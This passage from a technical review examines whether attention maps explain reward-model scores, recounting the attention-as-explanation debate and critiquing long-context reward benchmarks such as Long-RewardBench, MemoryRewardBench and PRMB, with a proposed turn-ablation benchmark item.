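Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the head's output at position $i$.

A complete attention map has one row of weights for every position, in every head and layer. For a reward model, people usually plot only the last token's row, because the score comes from that token's hidden state. In the final layer, this is the only row that can affect the score. In lower layers, other rows can affect it too, because they shape the hidden states that the last token attends to in later layers.

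### What a map leaves out

An attention map shows only the weights, but the head's output also depends on the values. Suppose a head compares the last token's query with three keys and gets scores of 3 for the start token, 1 for "wheelchair" and 0 for "Lisbon". The weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the start token's value has length 0.1 and the value for "wheelchair" has length 2, they contribute vectors of length 0.08 and 0.23 to the output. The start token therefore contributes about a third as much as "wheelchair", despite having seven times the weight.

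Attention sinks make this a practical problem. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and a common explanation for sinks is that models learn to put the weight on a token where it does little harm. With causal attention, the start token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every conversation. Attending to it therefore adds no information about what the user said, although the amount of weight it receives may vary between conversations.

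A special token later in the sequence, such as the marker after the last user message, is different because its hidden state may summarise the conversation so far. An attention map can't show whether weight on that marker means that the head is using this summary or that no token was useful to it.

Ordinary tokens also pick up information from earlier ones. Suppose that in layer 10, the word "step-free" in reply A attends to "wheelchair" in the user's first message, and the model encodes that the two fit together. In layer 20, the last token attends to "step-free". The wheelchair message has affected the score, but the last token's row of the attention map puts all the weight on the response.

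Because the context comes before the response, its hidden states are the same whether reply A or reply B follows. A turn in the context can therefore affect the margin between the two replies only through the positions after the context, which are the response's own tokens and the markers around them. An attention map meant to explain a margin should include the rows for all those positions, for both replies.

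Averaging over heads hides differences between them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer. If one head puts 90% of its weight on "wheelchair" and the other 31 put none, the layer's average is about 3%, which would hardly show up on a heat map. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show which of the two replies a turn favours.

### The maps of Dou and colleagues

Dou and colleagues mapped attention in their ordinary reward model on the HH-RLHF validation set. They divided each context into five equal segments and averaged the attention weights over groups of four layers. The table gives one total for the five segments and one combined figure for the start and end tokens.

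| Layers | Start and end tokens | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5–8 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 9–12 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 13–16 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 17–20 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 21–24 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 25–28 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model gives a lot of attention to special tokens, some to the response and only a little to the context. They are clearly right about the special tokens, but the weights don't support ranking the response above the context. The context gets more weight than the response in five of the seven groups, the same in one, and slightly less in one. If we leave out the special tokens, the context gets 59% of the remaining weight.

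Contexts are often longer than replies, so the average reply token may get more weight than the average context token even when the context gets more weight in total. For example, a 300-token context with a total weight of 0.15 averages 0.0005 per token, while a 50-token reply with a total weight of 0.10 averages 0.002. Comparing weight per token would also be reasonable, but the map doesn't show it.

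The end tokens are the hardest part of the map to interpret. The input has one after the context and another after the response, but the map has a single column for both, with weights between 0.27 and 0.40. Some of this weight could be on a summary of the context, in which case the model would rely on the conversation more than the context column suggests.

This map also stops at layer 28, so it omits the four layers closest to the score. A second map covers all 32 layers, using conversations from RMB, a separate benchmark for reward models. In that map, the context gets 0.11 to 0.19 in each group and the response gets 0.10 to 0.15, so again the response doesn't dominate.

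They also compared attention on RMB pairs the model judged correctly and incorrectly, and reported that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly. But in both maps, the weights on the ten context segments sum to about 1 in every row, so they show only how attention is divided within the context. A model could give the context 30% of its attention when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, or the reverse, and these maps would look the same.

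The maps do differ between correct and incorrect judgements. In layers 5 to 8, the first fifth of the context gets 0.37 of the context's attention weight in correct judgements and 0.16 in incorrect ones. The last tenth gets 0.13 in correct judgements and 0.23 in incorrect ones. By layers 25 to 28, these differences have almost disappeared.

One explanation is that attending to early turns helps the model judge correctly. Another is that the two groups contain different conversations. For instance, pairs that are easy to judge might have long opening messages that attract attention whether or not they help the model judge. Removing the early segments from both groups would help distinguish these explanations, because if the first is right, the removal should do more harm to the correct judgements.

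### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about how to interpret attention weights long before anyone mapped them in reward models. Most of the experiments in that debate used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the network uses that average to classify the text.

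Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out effect. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs.

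On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out effects. On a task that sorts posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the τ between attention and leave-one-out effects was only 0.05 and 0.14 for the two classes. Gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

The agreement improved when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately. On IMDb, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement by mixing information between words, so that a weight on the hidden state for "waste" isn't simply a weight on the word "waste". A 32-layer transformer mixes information far more thoroughly.

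Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, and often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the altered weights highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction.

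Hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights on those notes usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes are strong evidence of diabetes, so the network has to attend to them.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the classification changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If large weights are important, removing the largest should change the classification far more often than removing a random one.

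They call the results for single weights a "tentatively positive picture", although in many cases neither removal changed the decision. But a later paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), summarises another of their findings as showing that gradients predict the effect of zeroing a weight better than the weight itself does. Zeroing a weight is also a smaller change than deleting a word, because other hidden states may still carry information from that word.

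In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied mainly to Jain and Wallace's use of altered weights. They argue that an alternative set of weights doesn't prove that the original weights played no part in the prediction. A network that averages 179 hidden states into one number can reach the same number in many ways, particularly if a researcher can pick new weights for each review.

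In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. Changing the weights should have little effect on a task that doesn't need learned attention, so they dropped both. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also retrained the same network from eight different random starting points. On the notes of patients without diabetes, attention differed a lot between these runs, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking. On short film reviews from the SST dataset, attention was fairly stable.

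Next, to avoid choosing new attention weights for each text independently, they trained an entire network to give the same predictions as the original but with different attention. The network did so on all four remaining tasks, though its attention differed less from the original's than in Jain and Wallace's search.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights helped a much simpler network that processes each word separately. One version of this network learned its own attention weights, while the others used weights fixed in advance. The table gives F1 scores.

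| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on three tasks and almost tied for best on the fourth. The deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four. So the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, even though another network can make the same predictions without them.

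Later work suggests that alternative attention weights are harder to find in some settings than in others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), changing how the original network was trained also made alternatives harder to find, except in one case on the diabetes data.

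The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation results convincing and accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Attention can be useful for plausible explanations without being reliable for faithful ones.

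An ablation study of dialogue turns needs explanations that are faithful to how the model computes its score, so the weak correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects is the more worrying result. That correlation was measured for single words in small classifiers. Summing the weights over a whole turn may cancel some of the noise, but deeper models mix more information between tokens, which may weaken the correlation further. Researchers therefore have to test it on the reward model itself.

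### Training a reward model to attend to relevant segments

AttnRM, the training method that Dou and colleagues used for the retrained model in the two edited dialogues, adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The terms use the score $s$ from the attention formula, before its conversion into shares. Let $c$ be the set of context tokens that the method targets, and let $\bar{s}_i$ be the last token's score for token $i$, averaged over layers. The two terms are

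$$Z = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \bar{s}_i \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} (\bar{s}_i - Z)^2}$$

$Z$ is the average strength of attention to those tokens, and $J$ measures how unevenly the model spreads it. (The published formula for $J$ sums over layers where $Z$ averages, presumably by mistake.) Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\text{margin}) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(Z_{\text{win}} + Z_{\text{lose}}) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(J_{\text{win}} + J_{\text{lose}})$$

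with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The subscripts refer to the inputs that end with the preferred and the rejected response. The model is rewarded for attending to the target tokens and penalised for putting most of that attention on a few of them. In the full method, the target tokens are those in segments that GPT-4o has labelled relevant.

Raising $Z$ doesn't necessarily raise the attention weights. If the scores of all tokens, including the start and end tokens, go up by the same amount, $Z$ rises but every weight stays the same, because the shared increase cancels in the softmax. In practice, the weights did change on RMB, where the context's share of attention, averaged over layers, rose from 0.13 to 0.33, mostly because the special tokens' share fell.

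Dou and colleagues trained both models on HH-RLHF and tested them on preference data from other sources.

| Test set | Ordinary model | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.21% | 62.59% |
| SHP | 52.05% | 53.97% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.24% | 58.08% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.68% | 68.31% |
| Average | 58.80% | 60.74% |

Accuracy improves slightly on all four sets. Dou and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so some of the improvement could be luck. The improvement is also far smaller than the change in the attention map, where attention to the context grew about two and a half times.

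They then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers on 100 prompts per dataset. The win rates below are for each version of AttnRM against the ordinary reward model, excluding ties. The familiar prompts come from HH-RLHF and the new ones from two other datasets.

| Version of AttnRM | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness term only | 54.7% | 54.1% |
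| Strength term only | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Both terms, whole context | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, segments chosen by Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, segments chosen by GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The full method clearly helps. If each column covers 200 prompts, as the published percentages suggest, the method won 74 comparisons and lost 42 on familiar prompts, and won 71 and lost 38 on new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce splits that uneven.

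It is less clear that choosing relevant segments matters. On new prompts, GPT-4o's choice of segments beats the whole context by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. Even the 6-point gap on familiar prompts is within one standard error. A stronger test would train the model to attend to segments GPT-4o labelled irrelevant. If that version did as well, the benefit would come from something other than attending to the right text, such as discouraging the model from relying too much on the special tokens. GPT-4o also judged the answers, so its segment labels could have steered the reward model towards GPT-4o's own preferences.

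More attention to the context doesn't always help, either. When Dou and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2, win rates fell to 57.6% on familiar prompts and 55.1% on new ones. They suggest that pushing the model too strongly towards the context leaves it paying too little attention to the response.

None of this shows that an attention map reveals which turns affect the score. Training the model to attend to relevant segments could improve its scores even if the maps of ordinary reward models are misleading. That training also makes the retrained model's own map weaker evidence, because the loss directly trains it to put high attention weight on relevant segments. The model could learn to do this while making little use of the values it reads from those segments.

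Deleting the relevant segments from both models' inputs would test whether AttnRM makes better use of them. If it does, its margins should change more than the ordinary model's. Deleting an irrelevant segment of the same length would serve as a control.

### When attention and gradients disagree

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with judges and uses two measures to study how models handle long inputs. Its attention analysis uses an artificial task in which some facts in a long text support the correct answer, others interfere with it, and the rest are irrelevant.

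For each type of token, the first measure is the fraction of tokens of that type that are among the $k$ positions a head attends to most, averaged over heads. If $k$ is 10 and the supporting facts contain 100 tokens, the measure can't exceed 0.1 for a single prediction step, even if all 10 positions are in the supporting facts.

The second measure multiplies each attention weight by a gradient:

$$\sum_{h} \left| A_h \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h} \right|$$

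Here $A_h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The formula contains no integral, although Tang, Ji and colleagues call it an integrated gradient. It uses the slope at a single point, so it shares the weaknesses of gradient times input.

The second measure shows that the important facts strongly influence the prediction, but the first shows heads attending heavily to irrelevant text instead. Tang, Ji and colleagues conclude that the model gets the answer wrong because it doesn't attend enough to the tokens that matter.

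Another reading is that a small attention weight was enough. If a supporting fact has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 20, the product is 0.2. If an irrelevant sentence has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, the product is 0.05. The model would then be using the fact more than the irrelevant sentence, despite giving it one-fiftieth of the weight, and the attention measure would be a poor guide.

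The measures may also capture different things. The loss is computed from the correct answer, even when the model gives a wrong one. A large product therefore shows that the attention on a token affects the probability of the correct answer, but the token may not have influenced the answer the model gave. Because the formula takes absolute values, a fact that makes the correct answer less likely can score as high as one that supports it.

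Tang, Ji and colleagues don't compare either measure with the effect of deleting the facts, which could settle which measure is better. Their task suits this test because they know where every fact is. One could delete each supporting fact, each interfering fact and an irrelevant passage of the same length, then check which measure better predicts the change in the judge's log-odds. Until someone does that, the disagreement between the measures is a reason to distrust attention maps, but not evidence that the gradient measure is right.

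### Learning which heads to use

Researchers initially took a reward model's attention weights more or less at face value. In 2024, for example, Chan and colleagues used them to divide a single reward among the tokens of a response. *Grad2Reward* and P2T later did the same with gradients.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry make the best case for attention. They use ablations to learn which heads are informative, whereas a plain average weights all heads equally. In one example, a language model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head attends strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words.

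Their method, AT2, gives every head its own coefficient. The attribution for a part of the context, such as a sentence $i$, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the generated text, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's coefficient. The coefficients are the same for every text.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random ablations on each, blocking attention to about half of the context. After each ablation, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original text. They then fitted the coefficients so that the sum of the attributions for the visible parts correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that text. This takes about 64,000 scoring runs, but only once per model, and attributing a new text then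 needs no ablations.

AT2 consistently beat gradient norms and plain average attention on the same two ablation tests used in *ContextCite*. It did about as well as fitting a separate formula for each text from many ablations of that text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task being tested.

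AT2 is also fast. Some efficient implementations of attention don't store the attention weights, but even when AT2 had to recompute them, it took less than half as long as one pass through the model. In another experiment, the researchers used AT2 to keep only the most important passages before a model answered questions. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention did.

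These results show that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of ablation, at least in the three language models tested. But the plain map doesn't show which heads carry that information, and identifying them took tens of thousands of ablations. The results are also stronger evidence than attention's good match with the annotations in *Tokengeist*.

AT2 explains generated text, not reward scores. To adapt it, one could measure the attention that the response and the last token give to each turn, and learn coefficients that predict a response's score after ablation. Applying the coefficients to both responses and subtracting would give each turn's predicted effect on the margin:

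$$\tau_t = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\,\big[a_{lh}(t; A) - a_{lh}(t; B)\big]$$

Here $a_{lh}(t; A)$ is the attention to turn $t$ when the input ends with response A.

Attention weights may predict a turn's effect less well for reward scores than for generated text. A model that copies a fact from a document usually attends to that fact, and hiding the fact makes the copied text less likely, so more attention generally means a larger effect in the same direction. With a reward model, a turn that receives strong attention can raise or lower a response's score. In the Lisbon conversation, "step-free" in reply A and "stairs" in reply B might both attend strongly to "wheelchair", one because it fits and the other because it conflicts. If the weights are equal, the formula predicts that the message containing "wheelchair" has no effect on the margin, although it may be the whole reason that A wins.

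Some heads might respond only to conflicts and get negative coefficients, which would solve the problem, but such heads may not exist. A safer goal would be to predict only the size of a turn's effect, then delete the turn and rescore the conversation to find the direction. AT2 could then pick out the three or four turns in a long conversation that are worth testing this way.

This saves work only when there are many conversations. With two responses per context, learning the coefficients from 2,000 pairs would take about 128,000 scoring runs. Running 32 ablations directly on each of 500 pairs takes only 32,000, so using attention would add work in a study of that size. The initial runs could be worthwhile for someone checking hundreds of thousands of preference pairs or monitoring a reward model during training, if the predictions still match real deletions on a fresh sample.

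## What long-context reward benchmarks show

The long-context benchmarks test many models on the same items and show that some judges fail on long inputs. But they contain only one version of each document or conversation, so separate ablation studies are still needed to show which parts affected a verdict.

### How Long-RewardBench produces weaker responses

*LongRM*, by Tang and colleagues, introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests judges and reward models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It has seven tasks, none of which is ordinary chat: questions about documents, summaries, learning from examples in the prompt, safety, citations, code and maths. In 1,000 of the items the model picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four responses.

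Each item starts with a question, a long text and a reference answer from an existing dataset. Language models write responses, and an automatic metric determines which is better. For summaries, the metric is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording a summary shares. To get weaker responses, Tang and colleagues often damage the text given to the model, for example by removing the documents that contain the answer, cutting off part of the source, or adding thousands of irrelevant tokens.

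This is a kind of ablation, but the judge still gets the full text. Suppose a contract sets a deposit of €900. A model given the whole contract answers "€900", and a model given the contract without that clause answers that the contract doesn't mention a deposit. A judge might pick the first answer just because it is more definite, without finding the clause. Running the judge with no context would show how often it can pick the right answer this way, but the published results don't include that test.

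### Accuracy from 4K to 128K

The table gives accuracy on the pairs for five judges, with the year each model came out.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B (2024) | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
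| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so it can't explain Gemma's zeros. Gemma 2 has a context window of about 8K tokens, and it evidently couldn't return a usable verdict on longer inputs. Llama's scores may have a similar explanation. If a judge gives a usable verdict on a share $u$ of pairs and is right on a share $a$ of those, its measured accuracy is $u \times a$. A score of 36.5% could come from a judge that answers 73% of the time and guesses, or from one that answers 45% of the time and is right on 81% of those. The second judge is accurate on long texts when it answers, but it often fails to answer in the required format. Reporting $u$ and $a$ separately would distinguish the two.

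Two judges did best on the longest inputs, probably more because the items change with length than because the judges handle long inputs better. The published percentages are consistent with 295 pairs at 4K and 115 at 128K. Safety questions make up 107 of the 4K pairs, but there are none from 32K upwards. At 128K, most of the pairs are questions about documents and code.

Half of the 1,000 pairs compare responses from two different models. The other half compare two responses from the same model, and Tang and colleagues say these are spread evenly from 16K to 128K. Only about 514 pairs fall in that range, so nearly all of them must be same-model pairs, and nearly all the shorter pairs must compare different models. A response may be easy to reject if the model that wrote it lost a large part of its source, which could explain the 81% scores at 128K.

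Tang and colleagues also claim that even strong judges drop below 50% once the context reaches 4K tokens. That result comes from a preliminary test of four judges on two kinds of task. On the full set of pairs at 4K, three of these judges scored 74.9% (Llama 3.3 70B), 58.0% (Selene-1-Mini) and 53.9% (Qwen3-8B).

### Reward models on the same benchmark

Most of the results are for judges, but Tang and colleagues also tested two reward models that give scalar scores. They reported those results by task rather than by length. The pairwise accuracy below is an average across tasks, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

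| Model | Type | Pairs | Rankings of two responses | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | Reward model | 72% | 41.0% | 50.1% |
| GRM-Llama3, 8B (2024) | Reward model | 56% | 55.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Judge | 63% | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Judge | 59% | 39.1% | 40.9% |

Both reward models have higher overall accuracy than every judge in the main results. Part of their advantage is that they always return a number, so they never lose points for a badly formatted verdict. The reward models' results are not broken down by context length, so we can't tell whether their accuracy falls as contexts get longer.

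The ranking results are hard to trust. Ranking two responses is the same task as choosing between them, yet the Skywork model is right on 72% of pairs and only 41.0% of two-response rankings. With 300 such rankings, 41.0% is about three standard errors below chance, and missing verdicts can't be the reason. The model may really tend to rank higher the responses that the automatic metric ranks lower, or the set-up may be faulty.

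The stated chance levels don't fit the metric either. Tang and colleagues define the ranking score as the share of positions that match the correct order, so guessing would give 33.3% with three responses and 25% with four. They instead list 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the chances of guessing the whole order. GRM's scores of 33.6% and 24.7% are well above those listed levels but no better than guessing on the metric as defined.

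### What the long-context training changed

Tang and colleagues also trained judges to handle long inputs. The models that label the training examples may themselves fail on long texts, so the researchers first pick out the passages that matter for the decision and have a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then put the irrelevant text back until the input reaches the target length, and train the new judge to give the same verdict on the long version. In a second stage, they train it to write explanations that agree with its verdicts.

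Training raised the accuracy of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a 2024 judge with a 32K window, from 0.8% to 73.9% at 128K. The 0.8% is one correct verdict in 115 pairs, so much of the gain probably comes from the model returning a verdict at all. Its accuracy stayed at 65.4% at 4K and rose only from 55.0% to 55.4% at 8K. Qwen3-8B (2025) improved from 53.9% to 60.3% at 4K and from 25.2% to 87.0% at 128K, but it lost 3.4 points on the short-context benchmark RewardBench.

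For the Skywork reward model, similar training raised the overall score by 2.3 points but left accuracy on pairs at 72%, so the gain comes almost entirely from the doubtful rankings. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.2% on document questions but fell from 80.5% to 73.5% on summaries and from 59.3% to 52.1% on safety.

### Newer judges

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran more recent models on 243 items from Long-RewardBench. Some of these models were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The table shows accuracy on the 216 items of up to 64K tokens. All the models in the table are from 2026.

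| Judge | 4K (59 items) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

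GPT-5.6 shows no collapse. With reasoning, it also got 24 of the 27 items above 64K right, so claims that judges become unreliable beyond a few thousand tokens are out of date for the strongest models. But the 64K column has only nine items, so one verdict changes a score by 11 points.

The zero for d1-ultra again reflects a limit on input length. The model has a 32K window, and its provider's service rejected or failed on 92 of the 243 items, which Subramanian counted as wrong.

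Opus 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 with reasoning on three short-context benchmarks, including JudgeBench (94.7% against 93.1%), but scored 11 points lower across the 243 long items. Either it handles long texts less well, or it judges responses by different criteria than the automatic metrics do. To find out which, people would have to read a sample of the pairs where the model and the metrics chose different responses.

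Subramanian also presented each long item in only one order. This matters most for Haiku, which changed 29.3% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the two responses swapped places.

### MemoryRewardBench

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing dialogue. In 800 of its 2,400 items, a memory system takes notes while working through a very long conversation, then answers a question from them. The judge receives the conversation, two sets of notes and the two answers, and picks the better set. The weaker notes come from a system that skipped updates on some turns. As in Long-RewardBench, the judge still sees the turns that the candidate's system missed.

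The 13 models tested were all judges. The table shows accuracy on the dialogue items, accuracy by length for all tasks combined, and the share of dialogue verdicts that stayed the same when the two candidates swapped places. The last figure isn't available for the two proprietary models.

| Judge | Dialogue | All, 8K | All, 32K | All, 128K | Same after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 68.3 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 68.8 | – |
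| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 67.1 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 63.3 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | 56.8 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 42.0 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 51.0 | 65.4 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 38.5 |

Several judges were most accurate at 16K or 32K, although Tang and colleagues write that accuracy always falls as the input gets longer. This is partly because the mix of tasks changes with length. Opus 4.5 did best on long-form writing (87.1%), which makes up 24% of the 8K items but 40% of the 16K ones. The change in mix alone accounts for about 3 of the 9 points its accuracy gained between those lengths.

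Qwen2.5-72B got much better with length on Long-RewardBench but worse on this benchmark, so neither trend shows how the model handles long inputs in general. Llama 3.3 70B got worse with length on both. Its exact scores are uncertain because the paper gives its overall accuracy as both 57.6% and 52.9%. As before, unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

When the order of the two candidates is swapped, a judge that guessed at random would pick the same candidate again on 50% of items, and one that always picked the first would never do so. Three of the four judges in the last column are below 50%, which suggests a preference for one position, missing verdicts, or both. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B was right 62.1% of the time when the better candidate came first and 33.6% when it came second, so many of its verdicts can't have been based on the conversation.

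Some of the labels are also debatable. When both answers were correct and the notes came from the Mem0 system, even Opus 4.5's choice matched the label only 45.9% of the time. In one published example, the question is what James is interested in. The preferred note records that he enjoys reading books. The rejected note gives the same information at greater length, with a date, and a careful reader could easily choose it instead.

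Tang and colleagues did remove topic tags from the judge's own input in one experiment. A memory system called A-Mem adds these tags to its notes, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 75.9% with them and 62.0% without. But all four judges' scores with tags are multiples of 1/29, so that condition probably had only 29 items. The tags are also part of the candidates, so this experiment doesn't test the use of earlier turns either.

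### Benchmarks built on multi-turn preferences

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how reward models choose between two replies late in a long conversation. It uses 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, each with six sessions. The context contains a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the most recent turns. The preferred reply is the counsellor's original. A language model writes the rejected reply with a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. Three practitioners who read 200 of the pairs chose the original 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

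| Model | Type | Best of two | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (2025) | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | Reward model | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | Judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |

Picking the best of five replies requires ranking it above four others, so the lower scores in the last column are expected. A model that judged each comparison correctly 86.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 56% of the time, which is below the best reward model's 67.0%. Zhou and colleagues instead take the lower scores as a sign that comparisons of two replies overstate a model's ability.

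That model's average accuracy rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, when there was more history. The extra history may explain the rise, but late sessions also cover different topics, such as preventing relapse, where good replies may be easier to recognise. Because a language model wrote all the rejected replies, style alone may be enough to identify many of them. A simple first test would be to remove the two summaries and score the same pairs again.

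*UXBench Pro* (2026) draws its preferences from real users instead. In some cases a user chose between two replies, and in others the user asked for a new reply, which the benchmark treats as the better one. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, because people also regenerate replies out of curiosity. The reward models receive a profile of the user along with the dialogue. If the profile repeats something the user said earlier, deleting the original message may not change the score, as with the second peanut statement.

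*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long responses rather than long contexts. It reports that reward models differ in how the position of an error in the response affects them, but this doesn't show how the position of a fact in the conversation would affect them.

### A benchmark item for one turn

To show that a turn matters, a benchmark has to score the same two replies in several versions of the same conversation. Suppose a user is planning a weekend in wine country. Early on she writes, "By the way, I don't drive", and the assistant thanks her for mentioning it. After a few exchanges about the weather and what to pack, she asks for a room under €100. Reply A suggests a €95 guesthouse next to the railway station. Reply B suggests a €70 farmhouse among the vines, with free parking, eight kilometres from the nearest station. Neither reply mentions whether she drives.

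The table gives A's lead over B for two imaginary reward models.

| Version of the conversation | Better reply | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| "I don't drive" becomes "I'll have a car" | B | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Without the exchange about driving | Unclear | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Without an irrelevant exchange of the same length | A | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A normal benchmark would contain only the original conversation, and both models would get it right. In the new benchmark, a model passes only if it prefers A in the original and B in the reversed version, so X passes and Y fails. A model that ignores the exchange about driving can never pass, and a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time. This is the reversal test from the RPR dataset, with the deciding fact moved to an earlier turn.

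The margins add detail to the pass rate. Changing the fact moves X's margin by 1.8 and Y's by 0.3. With the last row as the matched control, the fact's effect is 0.8 for X and −0.3 for Y, so Y's margin changes more when small talk is removed than when the fact that should decide the matter is removed.

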